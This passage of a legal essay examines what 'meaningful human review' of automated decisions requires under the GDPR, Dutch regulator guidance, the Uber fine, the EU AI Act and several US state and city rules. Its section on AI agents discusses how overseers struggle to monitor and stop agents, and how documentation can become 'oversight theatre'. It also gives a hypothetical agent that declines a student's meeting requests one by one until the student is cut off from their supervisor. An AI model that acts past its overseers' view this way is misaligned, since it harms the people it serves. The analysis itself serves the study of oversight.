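EU judges read laws in the context of EU law as a whole, so the authority had some basis for this. But the AI Act, passed in 2024, is weak evidence of what legislators wanted when they passed the GDPR in 2016. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR also covers simple software that follows fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, was more careful. The EDPS (2026) noted in a checklist on human intervention that the AI Act and the EU institutions' version of the GDPR provide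 for such intervention "in different contexts".

The Dutch authority also mentions other purposes. In the draft, it connects human judgment with dignity, protection against machine errors, and attention to individual circumstances, for which it cites Binns. When it announced the final text in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it explained that human intervention is meant to ensure careful decisions and prevent unintended exclusion or discrimination.

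These are all reasonable aims, but the lending example showed that one reviewer can serve some and fail others. The draft concedes that reviewers have biases too, and that removing those biases can be a reason to prefer an algorithm. It does not rank the aims for cases where they conflict. An organisation that follows the guidance will probably have a better review process but may still not know which failure the authority would punish.

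The authority says its draft is not a checklist, because each case depends on its context and not every question will apply. But much of the practical advice consists of questions, including eight on relevant factors, such as whether reviewers can correct the algorithm's data and whether they know what the organisation expects of them. Compliance staff will be tempted to use these as a checklist anyway. The authority has good reason to resist this, since a bank could answer "yes" to all eight and still have employees who click without reading. However, a bank that takes the questions seriously cannot tell how many good answers are enough.

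In a paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a process guarantees little by itself. In May 2026, it published a checklist of features that could make oversight as effective as possible, with a disclaimer that the checklist was not a formal tool for assessing compliance.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began in France, where 171 drivers went to a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French authority in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU.

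The new decision concerned events between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and deactivated them permanently if the low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income through Uber while their accounts were closed. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

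PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which it put at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion, and the actual fine was a little under half of that. The published summaries do not divide the fine between the ban on automated decisions and the duty to inform drivers, so it is impossible to tell how much of it was for the lack of human review.

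Uber called the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It added that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it doesn't show how many drivers Uber's software suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

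The fine is large enough to make other companies look at their procedures, but it doesn't settle whether a click counts as human intervention. CNIL, the French authority, described the findings as showing a "complete absence of human intervention". On those facts a textualist would conclude that the decisions were based "solely" on automated processing, since no person took part. A purposive judge would agree, because without a reviewer nobody could correct errors, listen to drivers or serve any other purpose legislators might have had in mind.

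The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Taken literally, this is a low standard that the bank's employee might meet. But her public statement is not a legal test, and the authority's own guidance sets a much higher standard.

If Uber proves on appeal that an employee took part in each permanent deactivation, the judges will face the harder question of whether that involvement was real, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did when it called Uber's earlier fraud reviews little more than symbolic. For the temporary suspensions, Uber's argument that they were brief mainly concerns whether they affected drivers significantly, and doesn't show that a person took part in the decisions.

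### Harder cases in tax and recruitment

The Dutch tax administration was a harder case for the authority because its employees examine people after software selects them. In October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted risk profiling without specific legislation, but required organisations to investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. It then examined whether the tax administration met such conditions.

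The tax administration, the Belastingdienst, summarised three concerns that the authority raised. The administration might not be able to show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful. It had no regular check for discriminatory processing. Meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or the administration could not yet show that it did.

The last concern combines two problems. If staff never examined a case, the selection did not depend on human judgment, but staff who examined it and kept no record may have done everything the authority wanted. By objecting to both, the authority puts the burden of proof on the organisation, much as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber.

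In an August 2025 letter, probably part of the same exchange, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) listed the condition that significant consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention. It also required that selection not automatically have other significant effects. Suppose software selects 500 tax returns, and an inspector later reads each one carefully. If the software freezes every refund when it selects the returns, the inspector's review comes too late to make the freeze a human decision, and a regulator who looked only at the quality of the review would miss this.

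European data protection authorities plan a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment for 2027, which will provide more cases of this kind. In these yearly actions, participating national authorities investigate the same subject and the EDPB combines their findings.

Most employers can point to a recruiter, so the authorities will find it harder to argue that no human was involved. If software ranks 400 applicants, a recruiter might read the top 20 applications thoroughly, reject 15 and invite 5 people to interview. The recruiter has the time, competence and authority that the guidelines call for, and the 15 rejections look like human decisions. But nobody opened the other 380 applications, and the software alone determined which ones fell below the cut-off. The employer might reply that a human chose to stop at 20, but that person only chose a rule. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions online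 recruitment without human intervention as an example of what worried the legislators, which supports treating those 380 rejections as solely automated.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The law that all this guidance interprets may change. Under the current Article 22, a bank may make a solely automated decision if doing so is necessary for a contract. Regulators have interpreted "necessary" strictly, asking whether an equally effective but less intrusive method exists. Since an employee could usually make the decision instead, a bank that relies on this exception risks breaching the article.

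In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR should apply even if a human could have made the decision. It also proposed replacing the individual's right "not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The second change might matter less than it appears to, because the CJEU already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions, and the new wording would still allow automated decisions "only where" a condition applied. Widening the contract exception would make a bigger practical difference.

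Allowing banks to let software refuse loans openly might even reduce token review, because they would have less reason to pay somebody to click to approve the software's decisions. A bank would still have to offer human intervention on request, which an applicant might prefer to a five-second click that takes the decision outside Article 22.

The drawback is that applicants would have to ask for human review. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human to intervene. Huq's point about appeals suggests that those who do ask may be the more educated and confident applicants. A reviewer who reads every file before a refusal also helps those who would not ask. The Commission's version would therefore be better suited to a law meant to let people contest decisions than to one meant to catch errors in every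 case.

The EDPB and the EDPS issued a joint opinion on the whole package on 10 February 2026. Their best-known objection was to a narrower definition of personal data. The Council's presidency, which drafts compromises between the national governments, took the opinion into account in its second compromise text in April. It also cited demands from several governments on Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that text, states that the compromise preserves the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the article's character as a right.

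The presidency kept some of the Commission's idea. In the next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, the article again begins with the individual's right, but recital 38 explains that the contract exception can apply even if a human could also make the decision. If this version became law, a bank could cite the recital to defend automating loan refusals, and an applicant could answer that a recital cannot broaden the word "necessary" in the binding text. The reform was meant to provide legal certainty, but this version would create another dispute about how far a recital can affect the binding text.

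The Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the current Article 22 of the GDPR applies until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a new version. In *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had tabled on the GDPR and a related privacy law, so the final wording of the article is hard to predict.

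### Have the regulators added duties of their own?

Barczentewicz (2026) complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council's version of the reform moves material from the statute into the recitals and gives more interpretive power to regulators whose "maximalist readings" made reform necessary. He is writing about EU data law in general, but his complaint is somewhat persuasive when applied to the guidance on human review.

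Article 22 does not mention competence, workload, training or the order of data on a screen. The Platform Work Directive and the British version of the GDPR show that legislators can write stricter wording when they want it. A textualist could infer that the EU's legislators chose the less demanding word "solely" and that regulators should not make the test stricter. Another problem is that the same authority that writes the guidance can later impose a fine of up to 4% of turnover.

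The guidance does not legally bind anybody, but it can still affect how organisations act and how courts rule. The Dutch authority calls its document practical help, and a court can reconsider a regulator's reading of Article 22 in full. Organisations that responded to the Dutch consultation understandably asked for the document's legal status to be clarified, as PPC Land reported. Digital Policy Alert's summary says the final text "mandates", "requires" and "demands", although the authority itself describes tools that can help. A compliance officer who reads the summary will treat the advice as an obligation. Regulators' advice can also decide a case, since the Amsterdam appeal judges took their standard of "more than symbolic" from the European guidelines.

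The better reply is to consider separately how much support each part of the guidance gets from "solely".

| What regulators ask for | Connection with "solely" | Reasonable use in a case about Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| More than a token gesture | Direct, because a reviewer who adds nothing leaves software as the only basis | Condition |
| Authority to change the decision | Close, because someone who can't affect the result can't contribute to it | Condition |
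| Competence | Looser, because an untrained person can still decide, though perhaps badly | Evidence, unless the enforcer can show that the law aims at better decisions |
| Considering all relevant data | Looser, because someone who read half the file still contributed | Evidence of how far the person assessed the case |
| Manageable workload, clear screens, training and monitoring | Indirect | Evidence of whether real assessment was possible |

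Suppose an untrained employee at the bank, working with a badly designed screen, reads a loan file for ten minutes and approves the loan the software had refused. A human plainly contributed to that decision. If the authority fined the bank under Article 22 for the missing training, it would be enforcing its guidance instead of the law. It might have a case under another part of the GDPR, such as the general duty to process data fairly, but it would have to argue that separately.

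The same lack of training counts heavily against a bank whose employees have approved 10,000 refusals without changing any. It helps explain why they never disagreed, and it weakens the bank's claim that they assessed each file. Investigators can use the guidance in this way to decide where to look, and the bank gets some warning of what evidence it will need. Without the guidance, the bank might not learn what the authority expected until it was fined.

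Legislators are now revising Article 22, aware of the regulators' test. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's May draft defines "solely" or adds "meaningful" to the article. Regulators can treat the omission as acceptance of their reading, while critics can reply that legislators could have enacted the test and didn't. The omission is weak evidence for either side, especially since the drafters were mainly arguing about the contract exception.

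In an April draft, the Council presidency proposed that national regulators should refrain from issuing guidelines on matters the EDPB had already addressed. The European guidelines already cover token review, so that rule could have prevented the Dutch authority from publishing its more detailed advice. By May the presidency had softened the proposal into a recital saying that national guidance should be consistent with the EDPB's. The Dutch guidance would probably meet that standard because it builds on the European test, though a company could argue that some of its questions go further than the EDPB did.

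## The EU AI Act: a stated aim that leaves choices open

Courts and regulators had to work out what a human is supposed to do under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act states the aim of human oversight in its binding text, so it is a good test of how much a stated purpose helps. A stated purpose makes token review much harder to defend. It helps less when a reviewer makes a real effort but does badly, or reduces one harm by increasing another.

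### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI for effective oversight. Under its second paragraph, that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore partly meant to catch problems that good data and testing failed to prevent.

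The third paragraph requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider of lending software might display the applicant's documents before the score, or instruct the bank to have a second employee check a sample of refusals.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

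| Ability | What it could mean for the bank's employee |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the software has seen few self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a low score can make a sound application look weak |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what the score predicts |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Being able to grant a loan that the software would refuse |
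| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halting all refusals after a faulty update |

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. This is the most concrete part of the article, because an inspector can count the reviewers and knows what they were supposed to check.

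Article 26 requires the deployer to take measures to follow the provider's instructions, to monitor the system, and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider these duties thin. They argue that the provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer has no clear duty to implement them, since a general duty to follow instructions may not extend to complex arrangements. This worry is fair for elaborate measures but less convincing for simple ones, because a bank that ignored an instruction to check a sample of refusals would plainly not be following the instructions.

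### What the aim settles

The employee who sees only the word "Refuse" and a score cannot interpret the output, notice an anomaly or find a reason to override it. A provider that designed such a screen would struggle to show that it enabled effective oversight. A bank that gave the employee no authority to change the result would breach Article 26. Textualists and purposivists should agree on both points, because the word "effectively" and the stated aim support the same reading.

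Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns whether the overseer was effective, with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording concerns whether a human was involved in the decision. They think someone who monitors an automated process and can step in may protect people better than someone who has to approve every decision and does so without thinking.

A bank could therefore meet the AI Act's duties with a capable team that monitors refusals and suspends the software when something looks wrong, even if nobody reads each file. Those refusals could still be "solely automated" under the GDPR. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) similarly concludes from the *OQ* judgment that a bank's compliance with Articles 14 and 26 does not by itself show that a human made the decision.

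### Which risk, and how much of it

The reference to "fundamental rights" makes the aim broad. The rights in the EU's Charter include human dignity, protection of personal data, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. An enforcer could therefore still read Article 14 as giving the reviewer most of the purposes discussed earlier, including correcting errors, preventing discrimination, respecting dignity and letting people contest decisions.

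These can conflict. In the earlier lending example, the reviewer who considered personal hardship reduced mistakes overall but increased them for one ethnic group. Article 14 does not rank these two results. Legislators settled one conflict of this kind elsewhere in the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that organisations may, under conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Legislators wrote no comparable rule for reviewers.

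Even a single right can be hard to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats the results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. From ten male and ten female applicants, the software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. An overseer might still think it fair. With so few applicants, the test effectively requires equal numbers, since selecting a fourth woman would bring the ratio to 100%. The provider's threshold does not bind the overseer, who must consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on fixed statistics.

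The amount of risk reduction required is just as uncertain. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this uncertainty to the Act's mixture of two legal traditions. Product safety law assumes that harm is measurable and accepts some baseline of risk. Fundamental rights law seeks the greatest possible protection and uses proportionality to decide how far that protection goes. The contrast noted earlier between "minimise" and "commensurate" fits this mixture.

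In the lending example, the sparing reviewer and the expert both reduced errors, though the expert removed far more. If any real reduction counts as effective, both are good enough. If the bank must reduce errors as far as it reasonably can, it has to explain why it did not hire experts, and the enforcer has to decide how much expense is reasonable. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no "ground truth" for what is safe enough. Better measurement would help show how many errors a reviewer leaves, but someone would still have to decide how many are acceptable.

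### Being aware of automation bias

The clause on automation bias requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but does not require anybody to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and they find little in the drafting record to explain why legislators chose only this one. In an opinion, the European Parliament had cited experiments on the problem and called for safe design, training and meaningful oversight to "overcome" it. The clause was already in the Commission's 2021 draft, so there is no sign that anybody deleted a stronger version. This weakens the inference a textualist might draw, that legislators deliberately settled for awareness.

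A provider could try to comply by putting a warning about automation bias on the login page. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to do this, and argue that it is not enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight. The opening of Article 14(4) supports them, since it presents the listed abilities as a way of implementing the first three paragraphs. A warning that changes nobody's behaviour does little to implement those paragraphs. But this doesn't mean a provider must eliminate the bias, and a court would have to read the word "aware" far beyond its ordinary meaning to require that.

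The provider also has the duty but controls only some of the causes of the problem. According to the research that Laux and Ruschemeier review, people defer to software partly because of how the screen presents information, which the provider controls. Tiredness, workload, training and accountability matter too, and these depend largely on the deployer. If the provider designs an excellent screen but the bank gives its employee 400 files in an eight-hour day, the employee has 72 seconds for each file, and the design can do little about that.

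Laux and Ruschemeier use Article 26 to give the bank, as deployer, some responsibility for addressing automation bias. They argue that the "necessary" training and support should include whatever the deployer can do to make its overseers aware of that bias. This is persuasive because "necessary" means little unless we know what the training is for, much like Fuller's unfinished sentence about improvements, and Article 14 states at least part of that purpose.

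The harder case is a bank that provides good training, enough time and full authority, but whose employee still accepts every recommendation. Read literally, Article 26 regulates whom the bank assigns and how it supports them, so the bank has complied. Laux and Ruschemeier would let an enforcer treat the bias as evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. Treating it as evidence rather than proof seems right, because one mistaken approval shows very little about the bank's arrangements. But if the bank's records show months of five-second approvals, the bank has reason to know that its training and support are not working, and it can no longer easily claim that they were all that was necessary.

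Proving the bias would be difficult. A single decision rarely shows it, because a careful reviewer and a deferential one can both accept the same recommendation. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect enforcers to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to overseers and check time stamps for signs of inattention. They would also need some idea of the right answer in each case, which is often unavailable when the dispute is about fairness.

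Providers might also overreact to the risk of deference by designing software to emphasise doubts about its own recommendations, which would encourage people to override good ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have been willing to tolerate some human error to keep people in control. That would explain why they named automation bias and left out its opposite, algorithm aversion. But tolerating such error conflicts with the aim of minimising risk, because people who resist the software can add errors overall, as the free overrider did in the lending example.

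The same problem can affect whether Article 14 applies at all. A provider can classify some systems as not high-risk if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The Act does not define "proper", and the provider classifies the system without a regulator's prior approval. For example, software might check a teacher's finished grades and suggest changes. If the teacher accepts every suggestion, the review that exempted the software from Article 14 may be the kind that Article 14 was meant to improve.

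### Overseeing AI agents

Legislators wrote Article 14 before the wide use of AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions with little supervision. An agent that decides loan applications could be high-risk, though not every agent is. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the fourth paragraph assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. Overseers would have to understand what an agent is doing in time to intervene, but it may work with other agents and act faster than overseers can follow. For a stop button to trigger automatically, somebody has to specify the dangerous events in advance. Reversing an action requires a safe state to return to. If a lending agent emails an applicant's employer to check a salary and reveals that the applicant is in debt, nobody can undo the disclosure.

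Constant supervision would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree but argue that people can exercise part of their oversight beforehand. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" of rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. The agent works within this agenda, and the person later inspects records of what it did and revises the agenda.

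The paper's example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It might decline a student's meeting requests one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until the student has lost contact with their supervisor. Checking every message would defeat the point of having the agent, and a periodic review might reveal the pattern too late. An agenda that gave priority to supervising students could have prevented this loss of contact.

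Baum and colleagues match their proposal to the abilities listed in Article 14. Readable records help the overseer understand and monitor the agent, reasons written into the agenda help the overseer interpret its behaviour, and revisions and automatic triggers provide ways to override or stop it. They would normally have the deployer write the agenda, under Article 26.

This reading is somewhat hard to square with Article 14's requirement that an overseer be able to override the system "in any particular situation", because an agenda deals with types of situation that somebody foresaw. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar weakness in automatic stop buttons. Revising the agenda helps the next student more than the one who has already lost a supervisor. Baum and colleagues also admit that agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", with impressive documents and no real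 control.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if those agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it. An authority that agreed could tell the bank not to use its agent for lending, however well the bank had trained its staff.

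### Dates, standards and guidance

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the readiness of supporting measures. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the duties will apply even if the technical standards are late again.

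A provider that follows a harmonised standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, came out in October 2026. The others, including the one on human oversight, are still in development.

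The German standards body DIN published the European draft on oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until October. It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, which suggests that the drafters did not think a warning was enough. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which is the problem that agents raise. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may do less to settle how many files a bank can give each employee.

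Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to cover other biases as well, hold deployers responsible along with providers, and refer to current research on how people work with AI. Referring to current research would let the requirements change as the evidence improves, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable. The standards may not settle that either. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the work on accuracy offers metrics and methods but no threshold for when a system is accurate enough to sell.

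If the standards did set thresholds for oversight, a committee drawn largely from industry would have made a choice that legislators avoided. Academics and civil society groups can take part but often lack the resources to do so. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

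The European Commission has issued guidelines on prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system (*AI Act* page), but apparently none specifically on Article 14. Some organisations have begun to write their own. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements for providers into questions about recruitment software. They warn that a provider building on another company's AI model may not get the technical information it needs, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the finished system.

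The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply, so no authority has fined anyone for breaching them, and no court has decided whether a trained but deferential reviewer is enough. The stated aim could influence cases sooner through the GDPR, because the Dutch data protection authority has already used it to help explain what human involvement means under Article 22.

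## American rules that define human involvement

The AI Act states an aim for human oversight but leaves enforcers to work out how much the human must do. American rules mostly describe what the human must know, examine or have power to change, and rarely explain what that work should achieve. These definitions can rule out the five-second click even when the reason for requiring a human is unclear. They help less when a reviewer does some work but perhaps not the right work.

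California's privacy act told the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules about automated decisionmaking technology but did not define the technology. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls that provision "essentially a placeholder". The agency had to decide which businesses would have duties. It made those duties depend on human involvement, so it had to define the term. It also had reason to be specific, because California's Office of Administrative Law can reject a regulation that the affected businesses could not easily understand. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* justifies the definition as necessary "to provide clarity for businesses" but doesn't explain what a reviewer who meets the definition should accomplish.

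The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, opens each group of detailed rules with a paragraph headed "Authority and Purpose", an obvious place to explain what human review is for. For the definitions, the stated purpose is "to define certain terms". The accompanying explanation, the department's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), promises clarity about when human review is "meaningful", but an enforcer still would not learn what the reviewer is for.

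Five American rules show the range of definitions, and of what a business gains or owes when a human meets them.

| Rule | What the human must do | Why it matters to the business |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Nothing specific, but the software must not dominate the decision | The tool escapes bias audits and notices |
| Colorado Privacy Act rules (since July 2023) | Give "meaningful consideration" to the data or the output, with authority to change or influence the result | The business may refuse a request to opt out |
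| California's privacy regulations (compliance by 1 January 2027) | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to decide | The technology falls outside the regulations |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Consider primary evidence, have training and authority, and not default to the output | The business must offer this review on request after a bad outcome |
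| California's SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Corroborate the decision, from the system's data or other information | The employer may act on an output it primarily relied on |

One example can test all of these rules. A warehouse company's software records how long each packer's scanner sits idle. It recommends dismissing a packer whose scanner was idle for 47 minutes on each of three shifts. Her manager, who has authority to refuse, opens the log from which the software calculated the figure, sees the same 47 minutes, and confirms the dismissal after four minutes. The manager does not open her personnel file, where a supervisor has noted that her scanner was faulty that week.

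*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon later said that supervisors could override the process.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for hiring or promotion must obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law doesn't require anyone to review the tool's output. Human discretion affects whether the law applies, because it covers only tools used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

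The council did not define "substantially". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did so in a rule it adopted in April 2023, after two drafts and several public hearings. Under the rule, a tool qualifies if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. Civil society groups had told the department that this definition was too narrow.

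An employer can stay outside the rule by giving the software's score the same weight as something else. Suppose a company adds up three scores out of ten for each candidate, one from the software, one from a recruiter who reads the résumé and one from an interviewer. Recruiters and interviewers tend to give everybody a seven or an eight, while the software's scores run from two to nine, so the software largely determines the ranking.

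| Candidate | Software | Résumé | Interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 7 | 7 | 23 |
| Second | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |

The second candidate got higher scores from both humans and still lost. The software's scores decided the result because they vary more than the humans' scores, even though they carry only a third of the formal weight. An employer that uses no formal weights is even harder to catch, because it can say that recruiters look at the score and then use their discretion, and nobody outside the company can easily disprove this.

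Local Law 144 does not cover dismissals, so suppose that the warehouse software had recommended against promoting the packer. A textualist would probably find that the company relied solely on the output, because the manager considered only the recommendation and the figures behind it. If the company added an annual appraisal and gave it the same weight as the recommendation, the same textualist would have to find that the law does not cover the tool. A purposive enforcer would object, because the audit exists to reveal whether a tool discriminates, and a biased tool harms candidates even when another factor counts equally. But the department wrote the definition, and it cannot easily enforce a broader one on employers who read the rule and designed their hiring process to fit it.

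Few employers have published audits. Some of the others may be breaking the law, but an employer that judges that humans retain discretion does not have to disclose that judgment.

### Colorado's three tiers

The Colorado Privacy Act gives people a right to opt out of profiling that contributes to important decisions about them. The state attorney general's rules under the act sort such profiling by how involved a human is. "Solely automated" processing has no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention. In "human reviewed" processing, somebody looks at the result without giving it meaningful consideration. In "human involved" processing, somebody gives "meaningful consideration" to the available data or the output, and has the authority to change or influence the outcome.

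In Colorado, a business must honour an opt-out from solely automated or human-reviewed processing. It may refuse an opt-out from human-involved processing if it explains, among other things, what the human did. Colorado classes token review separately, as human-reviewed processing, so adding it does not let a business refuse an opt-out. This is neater than the European approach, in which regulators had to reach the same result by interpreting the word "solely".

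The act does not protect people as employees, so the packer could not use it. A prospective tenant could use it if a letting agent confirmed a refusal after reading only the data the software had used. On a textualist reading, the agent has a good defence, because the definition requires consideration of the data "or" the output and mentions no other information. The consideration must also have been "meaningful", and an agent who studied the data with an open mind can say that it was.

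A purposive enforcer would ask why a human's involvement should take away the tenant's right to opt out. The agent did enough if the reason is that a human can catch the software misreading its data, but not if the reason is that a human can notice what the data leave out. The definition is quite effective at excluding people who only click, but for anyone who does more, whether their involvement is "meaningful" still depends on the rule's unstated purpose.

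### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025) lists Colorado's rules among the agency's sources, but the agency wrote a different test. As Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the regulations, they cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decisionmaking, meaning that a business uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement". Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* adds to the test in the table that the reviewer must be able to make or change the decision based on the analysis.

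The agency initially proposed broader regulations, which in the November 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a manager used as a key factor. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) gave two spreadsheet examples. A business that analysed its best managers' characteristics and promoted junior staff who shared them was using automated decisionmaking technology, but a manager who used a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' evaluation scores was not using it.

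Businesses objected, some on textualist grounds. One comment, published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, argued that "automated decisionmaking" was a European term of art for decisions based solely on automated processing, and that dictionary definitions of the two words supported the same reading. In May 2025 the agency replaced "facilitate" with "replace" and deleted the examples. It said it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use "at this time" and simplify implementation for businesses.

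The agency describes that higher-risk use as one "without any human involvement", but it defines human involvement much more strictly than that phrase suggests. A manager who reads every file carefully but has no power to refuse does not count as human involvement under its definition.

The packer's manager understood the log and had authority to refuse, so the case depends on the regulation's phrase "any other information that is relevant". A company lawyer would say that the log is information other than the output, and that the manager reviewed it. The better textualist answer is that the supervisor's note was relevant and was in the company's own file, but went unread. "Any" surely includes the personnel file of someone the company is about to dismiss, even though it can't sensibly mean every fact in the world.

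The agency's reasons give a purposive enforcer little guidance. The wish to simplify implementation supports a generous view of the manager's work, while the privacy act's general aim of protecting people supports a strict one. The drafting history shows only that the agency dropped its plan to regulate every decision in which software was a key factor, and the agency did not relax the test for human involvement. On these facts, a purposive enforcer would probably reach the same result as the textualist, for much the same reason.

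The company may still use software to dismiss employees, but it must give notice beforehand, explain the software's logic on request, and either let employees opt out or let them appeal to a human reviewer. The definition determines who has these duties, but doesn't itself require anyone to review a decision.

### Colorado's new right to review

Colorado's legislators passed SB 26-189 in May 2026 to replace a 2024 act on high-risk AI that had never taken effect. It covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), as introduced, defines this as output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Having a person make the decision does not exempt the software, so a Colorado employer has less to gain from adding one. Zweifel-Keegan calls the California and Colorado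 thresholds "vastly different".

According to the official summary of the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), somebody who suffers an adverse outcome can then ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The bill defines the reviewer in unusual detail, and the signed act keeps that definition, as Holland & Knight (2026) describes. The reviewer must have training, authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and enough information to understand the software's purpose, limits, inputs and main reasons. The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and "not default to the system output". The business is required to offer the review only where doing so is commercially reasonable.

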